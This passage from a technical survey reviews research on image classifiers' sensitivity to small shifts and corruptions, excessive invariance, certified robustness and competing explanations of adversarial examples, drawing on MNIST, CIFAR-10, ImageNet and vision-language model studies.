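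This seems to contradict Azulay and Weiss, who found that invariance doesn't extend beyond familiar pictures. Letters and digits do look alike, and training on moved digits helped little with clothing or three-dimensional objects. But Biscione and Bowers attribute those failures to forgetting, because the later training at one position overwrote some of what the network had learned. To check this, they compared the values just before the last layer for the same object at two positions, using

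$$I = \frac{T - U}{1 - U},$$

where $T$ is the average similarity between two positions of the same object and $U$ the average similarity between different objects. Subtracting $U$ matters because some untrained networks produce nearly the same values for every image, which would otherwise look like perfect invariance. For kinds of objects the networks had never seen, $I$ averaged 0.83 after training on moved pictures, and it dropped after further training at one position.

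So networks can learn a fairly general tolerance for position. With a value of 0.83, the answer can still change, especially when the margin is small. The two studies may have measured different failures, since a network can recognise an object across the whole canvas and still change some answers when the object moves by one pixel, because of aliasing.

### Fifteen ways to corrupt a digit

*MNIST-C*, whose noise results came up earlier, applies 15 changes to the MNIST test images, chosen from 31 candidates for being varied, realistic and harmless to a human reader. Shear, scaling, rotation and translation alter the geometry. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, spatter covers parts of the digit with splotches, and a stripe inverts a vertical band in the middle. The Canny edges version replaces the digit with its outline. The table gives each network's error rate, with the range for three adversarially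 trained networks in one column:

| Corruption | Plain convolutional | Three adversarially trained | Capsule | Schott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.1–1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Shot noise | 1.7% | 1.6–2.0% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Impulse noise | 4.8% | 42.5–49.7% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Glass blur | 6.0% | 5.3–6.1% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| Motion blur | 6.3% | 6.5–7.6% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Shear | 2.3% | 2.6–3.0% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
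| Scale | 4.0% | 7.7–14.1% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Rotation | 6.3% | 7.5–8.6% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Brightness | 2.7% | 55.4–89.6% | 80.3% | 1.9% |
| Translation | 43.7% | 39.6–46.3% | 36.3% | 49.8% |
| Stripe | 8.5% | 19.8–37.5% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Fog | 8.3% | 34.8–49.9% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| Spatter | 2.2% | 4.0–4.4% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Dotted line | 1.9% | 6.9–11.1% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Zigzag | 8.2% | 17.9–29.9% | 16.2% | 3.8% |
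| Canny edges | 32.8% | 17.4–20.2% | 21.5% | 37.2% |
| Average of the 15 | 9.3% | 20.0–22.5% | 23.9% | 18.6% |

(The averages published in *MNIST-C* are slightly better because they count the clean digits as a sixteenth row.)

Translation and Canny edges account for more than half of the plain network's errors. The network misclassified 43.7% of translated digits, while Engstrom and colleagues found an error rate of 10.2% even for the worst shift of up to three pixels. The shifts in *MNIST-C* are probably larger, and the networks also differ.

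The plain network has the lowest average error, while the five with special training or designs make at least twice as many errors. *MNIST-C* suggests that the three adversarially trained networks do worse because of thresholding, which means rounding each pixel to black or white. A network can learn to do this by itself during adversarial training. If fog or extra brightness then lifts the background past the threshold, rounding turns it white and the digit disappears.

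Thresholding can't be the whole explanation, because the capsule network also failed on bright and foggy digits without adversarial training. Adversarial training also doesn't always do harm. The same three networks did better than the plain one on Canny edges, and *MNIST-C* cites earlier work in which adversarial training improved results on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels may account for much of the damage on digits.

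Training a network on a corruption removes most of the errors that corruption causes, but helps little with other corruptions. When the plain network trained on 30 of the 31 candidate corruptions, its average accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

### Larger networks, including transformers

Networks trained on huge collections of pictures might be expected to have outgrown the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested several of them with realistic moves, where one column or row of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures and OpenCLIP from two billion pictures with captions. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and AFC is a convolutional network designed to withstand circular moves. The table shows how often a move of one pixel changed the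 result:

| Network | Label, random move | Label, worst move | Most similar picture, worst move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

For the last column, Shifman and Weiss used the network's internal values to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether the move changed which picture that was. It did for about 40% of pictures, which they describe as a significant change in the representation. That seems too strong, because several of 1,300 golf ball pictures may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change can then decide which comes first. The label columns are a better guide to classification errors, and they show clear progress since the ResNet-50, though not for OpenCLIP.

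Their remedy works with any existing network. A fixed formula scores every smaller square within the picture, and the network sees only the square with the highest score. After a small move, the same square usually wins again, so the network gets exactly the same input. Suppose that the smaller square can lie in $m$ different positions along each side of the picture, and that the best one is equally likely to be anywhere. The probability that some move of up to $d$ pixels changes the answer is then at most

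$$1 - \left(\frac{m-2d}{m+2d}\right)^2 .$$

A square of 140 by 140 pixels has 85 possible positions along each side of a 224-pixel picture, so the limit for one-pixel moves is 9%. In practice, the worst one-pixel move changed DINOv2's label for only 1.2% of pictures, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The formula doesn't need to find the object, since a random formula did almost as well.

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are vision transformers, which have a similar downsampling problem. They cut the picture into patches on a fixed grid, so moving the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Transformers typically also add a code for each patch's position. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, rebuilt a small transformer to avoid both features. They replaced the abrupt cutting with gradual, blurred downsampling and left out the position codes.

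They also used a form of attention (the step that combines information across patches) whose mixing weights come from sums over all positions. These sums stay the same when the whole picture moves. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst circular move rose from 70.9% to 81.3%, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (82.0% before and 81.8% after). The rebuilt network also withstood half-pixel moves, which adaptive sampling handles less well, but it needs more computation.

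Vision-language models add a language model to such an image encoder. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, give an example in which they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes" for the original picture and "no" after a circular shift of two pixels. They also took a set of deliberately tricky questions and moved each picture sideways by up to 16 pixels. Across five open models, 4% to 8% of the moved pictures got a different answer, and 11% to 24% of the original pictures had at least one move that changed the answer. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were similar, with 19% and 17% of pictures affected at least once.

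The rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were just as high on three more ordinary sets of questions, even though tricky questions probably leave a model less certain. Answers that stayed the same under all the changes were much more likely to be correct, which fits the idea that small moves mostly flip answers with small margins. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may well be steadier.

Tests on robots are more recent but use larger shifts. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) covers two models that turn camera pictures and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements. Their average robustness score fell from 102.5 to 64.2 as the camera picture shifted further. A large shift can push the object the robot needs out of view, so part of this drop reflects missing information, which shift invariance can't restore.

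## Networks that ignore too much

A program that always answers "3" passes every one-pixel test, but its low accuracy makes the flaw easy to detect. A network can be both accurate and stable and still ignore something important.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* illustrates this with points on two spheres. Each point has 500 coordinates. Points of the first class lie at a distance of 1 from the centre, and points of the second class at 1.3. A classifier that uses only the first 490 coordinates to compute the distance still classifies nearly every test point correctly.

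Enlarging the ten ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere can move it to the outer sphere, a distance of about 0.7. This changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. Shifting length from the visible coordinates of an outer point into the ignored ones can cause the opposite error. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. A stability test can find only this second error, and only if it starts from outer points.

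### Turning an "8" into a "3"

To test digit networks for excessive invariance, you need images that have changed class for people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built such images from MNIST with as few pixel changes as they could. For a test image of an "8", the method works like this:

1. Collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
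2. Turn each by up to 20 degrees, move it by up to six pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the "8" in the fewest pixels. In the published example, this is a "3".
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy each possible combination of clusters into the "8". A network trained to generate digits then scores how plausible each result is as a "3".

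The example has three clusters and so eight combinations, but one cluster is enough to turn the "8" into a "3". Dropping unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The method doesn't use the network under test, so the same images can be used to test any network.

Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. For 55 of the 100 altered images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. For 34, at least 70% still chose the original digit, and they didn't agree on the rest. (The published count for the rest is 18, which would make 107 images.) The successful changes altered a median of 25 pixels, about 3% of the image. The weakest of the digit searches described earlier changed more pixels than that on average, so some of the new answers it produced may have been correct.

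Tramèr and colleagues ran six networks on the altered images that people now placed in a different class. The percentages match counts out of 55, so 80% means 44 images. The middle column comes from a separate test, in which an ordinary attack changes up to 25 pixels to make the network fail and the network's answers are scored against the original label.

| Network | Correct under a 25-pixel attack | Matches people's new label |
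|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% |
| Sparse Fourier defence against few-pixel changes | 45% | 38% |
| Schott and colleagues' classifier | 43% | 58% |
| The same with thresholded input | 63% | 47% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity up to 0.3 | 0% | 56% (outside its limit) |
| Adversarially trained, L2 up to 2 | 40% | 27% (outside its limit) |

The ordinary network did best. Its answers change easily, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because a random switch to another digit would match the new label only one time in nine.

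The defences in the last two entries were only meant to cover smaller changes than these, so their errors don't contradict what was claimed for them. Every pixel that the method marks changes by more than 0.5, which exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.3. Twenty-five such changes give an L2 distance of more than $\sqrt{25 \times 0.5^2} = 2.5$, which exceeds the L2 limit of 2. Still, both defences misclassified many of these images, while an ordinary network classified most of them correctly.

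In the table, networks that better resist 25-pixel attacks don't always agree less with people. The most resistant network has the third-lowest agreement, and the one trained against L-infinity changes has no resistance but still agrees less than the ordinary network. The six networks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. A more controlled experiment used one design and varied only the size of the changes in adversarial training. As that size grew, resistance to 25-pixel attacks rose from 41% to 65%, and agreement with people on the altered digits fell.

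### A correct proof and a wrong answer

For changes with an L-infinity limit, Tramèr and colleagues blended each digit with an aligned image of another class as far as the limit allowed. People saw a different class in 21 of 100 images at a limit of 0.3 and in 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand at the 0.4 limit, using a program that enforced it, and people saw a different class in 88% of them.

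If each pixel can change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a white stroke can fade to 0.6 while the black background beside it brightens to 0.4. An old stroke can nearly vanish and a faint new one can appear. At a limit of 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, and no network could identify the original digit correctly in every case.

Another research group had published a network with certificates for 87% of the test digits at a limit of 0.4. A certificate is a proof that no change within the stated limit alters the network's answer on a given image. On the 100 blended images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the study's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

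The proof is correct all the same. For each covered digit $x$ with label $y$, it establishes that

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le 0.4 .$$

The proof covers only the network's answer $f$, not $h(x')$, the digit a person reads in the altered image. Calling the result "87% accuracy under attack" assumes that $h(x') = y$ for every altered image, which is false for many of them. When a change within the limit makes a person read a different digit, the proof guarantees that the network is wrong.

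The 12% figure comes from images that someone altered to change their class. It is weak evidence about random changes of the same size, most of which would probably leave the digit readable.

A network can also be excessively invariant to changes well above the size it was trained against. Networks trained against changes of up to 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly when an ordinary attack could make changes of up to 0.3. On the blended images with changes of 0.3 or more, they agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. The training had made them ignore some large changes that alter the digit, even though it hadn't protected them from ordinary attacks of that size.

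### Why no distance limit is right everywhere

The certificate would cause no trouble if every image within the limit showed the same digit. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that no smaller limit would be just right as long as the distance measure doesn't match human judgement about which images belong together.

Sliding a "1" sideways by one pixel changes about 100 pixels, while 25 are often enough to turn one digit into another. So by L0 distance, an image $x$ can have a near neighbour $x_2$ that shows a different digit and a more distant one, $x_1$, that shows the same digit. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a new class for people, and suppose a network keeps its answer on $x$ under all changes of up to $\varepsilon$. There are two cases:

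- If $\varepsilon \geq \varepsilon^*(x)$, the limit takes in $x_2$, and the network must misread it.
- If $\varepsilon < \varepsilon^*(x)$, the limit leaves out $x_1$, and the network may misread it.

The argument is weaker in the second case, because the network doesn't have to make the error. It might classify the shifted digit correctly for some other reason, such as training on shifted digits. Choosing a limit can't by itself eliminate both errors, but a network might still avoid both.

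A distance measure that matched human judgment would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classification. Suppose you had a distance by which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. You could then keep one example of each digit and classify any new image by its nearest example, without mistakes. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives you such a distance, since you can set it to 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

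*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) seems to contradict this. It found that in four image datasets, images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual attack limits, and it proved that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust. But it measured only images in the datasets. The altered digits lie between the classes, where people can still name a digit but MNIST has no images. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large set of centred, cleaned-up digits might not contain them.

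### Features that are too robust

The gap between classes explains how a network can fit its training images while ignoring changes that matter to people, but not why it also does well on test images. For that, the images must contain a feature that predicts the label, survives large changes and isn't what people use to classify the images. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust and construct a small example.

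Each input has a hidden class $z$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature is $x_1 = z/2$, and people label the input by its sign. The second feature, $x_2$, equals $z$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

and $-z$ otherwise. In the world at large $k$ is big, say 100, so $x_2$ has the right sign only 50.5% of the time. Collecting a tidy dataset removes unusual cases and brings $k$ down close to 1. At $k = 1.02$, the sign of $x_2$ is right 99% of the time.

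A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is then 99% accurate on the dataset. Since $x_2$ is always 1 or −1, no change of less than 1 can flip its sign, so the classifier also looks 99% accurate under attacks of up to 0.99. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 to $x_1$ reverses the human label without changing the classifier's answer. An attacker can do this to any input the classifier gets right.

(The example contains many further features, each only faintly related to the class. An ordinary classifier adds them up, which makes it sensitive to tiny changes spread over all of them. One dataset can thus produce both kinds of error.)

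Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the counterpart of $x_2$ in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count should be a poor guide to whether a handwritten digit is an "8" in general, since a "1" drawn with a thick marker can contain more ink than a thin "8", but it predicts an "8" fairly well in MNIST. It also changes little when every pixel is altered by up to 0.4, because most pixels are close to 0 or 1 and stay on the same side of one half. Tramèr and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't show that any particular network counts bright pixels. They have only indirect evidence that overly robust features exist, which is that the certified network couldn't have reached 87% on test digits without some.

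### Training on moved digits and on altered digits

If cleaning the dataset creates these features, putting some variety back should weaken them. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they first rotated and shifted slightly and then altered within an L-infinity limit. Larger limits made it harder to train a network that withstood both kinds of change, as one would expect if some of the training images no longer show the digit on their label. The resulting networks agreed with people on the altered digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but for large limits they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

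A more direct remedy is to train on images of digits that have been altered into a different class, with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, generated 500 such images with the method of Tramèr and colleagues and had ten people label them. They tested on 100 images that people had altered by hand.

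| Training | Clean digits | Small changes, L-infinity up to 0.3 | Matches people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gave a better balance than adversarial training alone. Accuracy on the altered digits rose by 13 percentage points, though it stayed below the ordinary network's 80%, and accuracy on small changes fell by 10 points. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network further with the labels that the algorithm assigned, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9%, worse than guessing.

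### Another digit with the same ten scores

None of these tests shows how far a digit can change before an ordinary network's scores react. For the invertible network from the experiment with planted pixels, you can work this out exactly, because you can run the network backwards to get an image from any values you choose for its ten class scores and 774 unused numbers.

Jacobsen and colleagues combined the ten scores of one digit with the 774 other numbers of a second digit, and computed the image that corresponds to this combination. The image looks like the second digit but has exactly the same ten scores as the first, so a "7" can get the scores of a "2".

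Many images share the same ten scores because the other 774 numbers are free to vary. These images include legible digits of other classes, not just variations in handwriting or meaningless noise. On ImageNet photographs, the same method replaced the object while preserving all 1,000 class scores. An ordinary ResNet with 152 layers can't run backwards, but a gradient search found images with nearly the same scores as a photograph of something else. After the digit network was trained with the extra loss described earlier, swapping the 774 unused numbers changed only the style of a digit.

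These images have no distance limit, so they don't show how a network responds to 25 changed pixels. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a seemingly conflicting result, in which adversarial training made it harder to find images of different classes with nearly equal scores. The two results are compatible because a network's answer stays the same as long as the same class scores highest, even if the other scores change a great deal.

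### Photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image set on which networks resisted sizeable changes. They expected the same problem in photographs, and gave the example of a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple. That edit had an L2 distance of 19, no more than that of some random noise that is invisible when spread over the whole picture.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) report in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that raising the L-infinity limit on changes during training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 65% with the standard method. At the larger limit, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the standard method still trains the network to answer "frog". Their own method trains the network to keep its answer only when a change probably preserves the class for people. If the change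 may alter the class, the target is a mixture of the network's outputs for the clean picture and for a more strongly altered one. This improved robustness at both limits. Because people can't label millions of images as they are altered during training, the method relies on substitutes for human judgement, including the network's own answers.

Addepalli and colleagues assumed that changes of up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, are invisible, but this limit may already be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network, which was 74% accurate under attack. They estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on the same test. By their estimate, a network that scored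 100% would disagree with people on about a tenth of the pictures. The study was small, and attacks on very robust networks tend to produce pictures that mislead people too, whereas attacks on an ordinary network may leave the picture looking the same. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers informal support, describing a lecture audience that mostly took an altered picture of a house for a road, as the network had.

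Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for excessive invariance in ImageNet networks without limiting how far a picture could change. For example, they start with a picture of a goose and change it step by step towards a picture of a terrier. From each step they remove the part along the gradient, which would change the network's confidence in "goose", and add a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final picture looks like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 still classifies it as a goose. Confidence in the starting class averaged 96% along the straight lines from the starting pictures to the final ones.

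On average, the final picture differed from the real target picture by at most 0.046 at any pixel. If you start from the terrier picture, this is a familiar failure, in which a tiny change makes the network answer "goose". Jacobsen and colleagues had already pointed out that one image can count as either error, depending on the picture you start from. The new finding is that an unbroken path connects the final picture to a real goose, and the network stays confident in "goose" all the way along it. When a standard attack alters the terrier picture instead, that confidence drops to nearly zero somewhere between the altered picture and a real goose.

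Balasubramanian and colleagues measured average confidence in the starting class over the triangle whose corners are a picture and two of these end points. Adversarial training raised this confidence from 56% to 83% for the ResNet-50 but lowered it from 68% to 59% for a vision transformer. The adversarially trained networks' end points also resembled their targets less closely, especially the transformer's.

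### Unreadable pictures and ignored evidence

A network can also keep its answer when people can no longer recognise the image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs as strongly as possible while keeping a ResNet-18's answer correct. At an L2 distance of 16, the network was still 100% accurate with nearly full confidence, while five volunteers were right 8% of the time. Adversarial training made no difference. Altered MNIST digits stayed mostly recognisable, judging by a second network that classified 94% of them correctly.

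This error differs from calling a picture an "8" after it has been changed into a "3". The volunteers chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the most heavily altered pictures, so there was usually no new class that the network should have recognised. The network's error was its confidence, as with the few white pixels that a network classified as a plane. Random noise of the same size also reduced the volunteers' accuracy to 5%. The figures for the strongest changes are based on very few judgements, with only 12 behind the 8%.

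Excessive invariance also occurs outside images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It used artificial graphs, where a reference classifier can replace human labellers. Every network tested kept the same answer for many nodes after their true class had changed. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) searched for graphs that differ in structure but produce the same internal values in a network, and reduced this invariance by changing the networks' design and training.

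For vision-language models, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) proposes an index that needs no new class. Given a picture $x$ and a question $q$, it blurs the region that the question is about, giving $x_\sigma$, and compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\big\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big).$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. An index near zero suggests that the model answered without using that part of the picture. It doesn't prove an error, because the rest of the picture may be enough to determine the answer, or the region may still be recognisable when blurred.

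## Telling the possible explanations apart

When a white dot changes a classifier's answer from "1" to "3", a sweep shows the dot's position and the new answer, but not the cause. Researchers have proposed three main causes. The network's behaviour may be arbitrary on images unlike those it was trained on. The change may imitate a pattern that predicts the label but that people ignore. Or training may put the boundary between classes so close to the images that a tiny change crosses it.

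A little geometry helps to compare them. The boundary between two classes is the set of images on which their scores are equal. Suppose it is flat near a given digit, at an L2 distance $d$, and let $u$ be the direction of the shortest path to it, scaled to length 1. Turning pixel $i$ from black to white moves the image by $u_i$ along that path, so it changes the answer only if

$$u_i \geq d .$$

The squares of the 784 components of $u$ add up to 1, so at most $1/d^2$ pixels can meet this condition. The limit is four pixels at a distance of 0.5 and 100 at a distance of 0.1. In the tiny network that Gopinath and colleagues studied, one "7" had 47 vulnerable pixels. If they all led to the same wrong digit, the boundary was within 0.15 of the image. The condition is only a guide, because real boundaries bend and changing a pixel from black to white is a big step.

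### Arbitrary behaviour away from the training images

In a fully connected network, $u_i$ for a pixel that was never lit in training comes from the random starting weights. If these weights cause the failures, the failing pixels should differ from seed to seed and be unrelated to the shape of the new digit.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the usual objection to the idea that these errors are bugs. Altered images that fool one network often fool others, and the networks may even give the same wrong answer, whereas two hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. A reader replied that programmers often write the same bug. The reply has some merit, because networks trained in the same way on the same images could share a mistake that doesn't come from any useful feature.

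The essay describes another such case, in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate two spheres like those in the previous section, with an ellipsoid as the boundary. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were the wrong length, so some points on the spheres fell on the wrong side. The network could reach this accuracy without getting the boundary right in every direction.

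### Patterns that predict the label but that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many failures come from something the network has learned correctly. Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0,$$

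and robustly useful if this average stays clearly positive when someone makes the worst allowed change to each image,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. A useful feature that isn't robust improves accuracy on the test set, but an attacker can manipulate it to make the network misclassify an image.

If an attacker can set one pixel freely, a feature that consists of that pixel alone is never robust, because the attacker can always make it indicate the wrong class. The planted pixels discussed earlier are the extreme case. But a network that adds up evidence from many pixels is much less vulnerable to a change in any one of them. On this account, one-pixel failures should occur mostly at positions that the network weights unusually heavily and where images of the new class really are brighter than images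 of the old one.

To test their idea, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which almost nothing a person can see agrees with the labels. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Then they did the following for each training photograph:

1. Pick a target class, either at random or always the next one in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
2. Change the photograph by at most 0.5 in L2, so that the network classifies it as the target.
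3. Save the altered photograph with the target as its label.

They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on clean photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups, with a limit of 3.

| Training images | Clean CIFAR-10 | Clean ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
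| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the network classified 43.7% of clean photographs correctly, even though everything that looked like a cat in its training set was labelled "deer". A network that had learned the visible shapes would have called clean cats deer and scored close to zero. This one must have learned the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on such patterns, the figure was only 5.8%.

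"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes a test that removed the faint patterns. For each training photograph, an unrelated photograph was altered until it produced matching internal values in an adversarially trained network. The altered pictures therefore contained mainly what that network responds to. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was 85.4% accurate on clean photographs and 48.2% accurate under changes of up to 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs was only 4.5% accurate under the same changes. Fragility therefore depends partly on what the training images contain.

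This is strong evidence for photographs and for changes spread over many pixels. It doesn't cover a single pixel in a digit.

### Replies to the features account

Several groups published comments in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the commenters who had been sceptical replicated and extended the results.

In the most relevant reply, which Ilyas and colleagues summarise, Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that fool one network but not others. A network trained on these images does not learn to classify clean ones. So some changes can fool a network without containing features useful for classification. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that useful but fragile features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

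Nakkiran's result also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart, because the changes that didn't transfer were also the ones from which networks learned nothing. Ilyas and colleagues found a matching pattern when they trained five network designs on the "next class" photographs. The original network's altered images most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those photographs.

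Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, criticises the definition. For a linear feature, a weighted sum $a \cdot x$ divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the loss of usefulness under attack is easy to calculate. If the attacker can change one pixel by up to 1, it is at most

$$\frac{\max_i |a_i|}{\sigma_a} .$$

Goh looked for useful but non-robust features among the main directions in which photographs of trucks and frogs vary, and found none that stood out. One can build such a feature by adding up many weak ones, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind. Another way is to combine a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. For example, a detector for the loops of an "8" could also put a large random weight on a corner pixel. It would predict the label, but changing that pixel could change its output, so it would count as useful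 and non-robust even though the pixel predicts nothing.

Replying to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures but point out that the "next class" experiment rules them out as the explanation for its result. If mixtures were the explanation, altering the images would flip only the useless part, and the new network would attach the loops to the wrong label and fail on clean images. The random-target result is less conclusive, because some visible evidence for the target can leak into the altered images. Goh measured this leakage in a separate comment and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

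### A boundary pressed against the data

Realistic images fill only a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. In the account given by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, training first moves the boundary between classes towards this surface until the two almost coincide. The boundary then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep changes in the scores at right angles to the surface make this fitting easier because they allow the dimples to be shallow, but they also mean that a tiny step off the surface crosses the boundary.

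In toy problems with two or three dimensions, you can watch both phases directly, but the evidence from real images is more indirect. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test photographs to the boundary fell during the first few training passes and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, so much of the closeness may come from the number of dimensions.

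On MNIST, Shamir and colleagues took a change that makes a network read an "8" as a "2" and split it into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. They approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The part along the surface was small and darkened pieces of the two loops, much as a person would to turn an "8" into a "2". In their examples of this kind, that part barely affected the network's scores. The part at right angles looked like noise and was almost enough to change the answer by itself.

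They also offer another explanation for the mislabelled photographs, using cats and guacamole as the two classes. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance $\varepsilon$ below the cat images. Each altered cat image is then moved down by about $2\varepsilon$ and labelled "guacamole". The new network's boundary lies $\varepsilon$ above these altered images, where the first network's boundary was. Unaltered cat images are above it, so the new network classifies them as cats.

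This explanation works only if the boundary stays close to the images. Every training image near the shifted cats is labelled "guacamole", so the labels alone don't require a boundary there. The network could fit them and classify the clean cats as guacamole too. The drawing also shows only two directions off the surface, "up" and "down". Real images have a great many, and altered images would transfer between networks only if the networks used similar ones. Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main problem their model leaves open. They regard the two accounts as complementary, with the off-surface directions corresponding to the fragile features.

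The model's prediction for a single pixel depends on how evenly $u$ is spread across the 784 pixels. If $u$ resembles a random direction, a typical component is 1/28, or 0.036, and the largest is about 0.12. A white pixel could then flip only digits that are already very close to the boundary. This fits the small shares of vulnerable digits in the sweeps, but most other explanations would fit them too.

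### Distances in different directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far one has to move an image to change the answer when only certain directions are allowed. (They call this distance the margin, but it is a distance between images and not the lead of one score over another.)

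The first experiment used artificial data with 100 coordinates, in which the two classes differed along one direction and everything else was noise. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly and learned to be almost insensitive to the noise. The median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction, but 102 when the search was limited to three random directions at right angles to it.

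Three random directions that were not at right angles to the informative one gave a distance of 28, because each contained a bit of it. One-pixel tests have the same problem, because a single pixel is rarely an informative direction and changing it mixes informative and uninformative directions.

For digits, the researchers measured distances along spatial frequencies, from low (broad changes in brightness) to high (fine detail). On MNIST, the distances were short along low frequencies and long along high ones. To find out whether this came from the network's design, they swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained again. A LeNet was 99.34% accurate on the swapped digits, and the short distances had moved to the high frequencies, which showed that they depended on the data.

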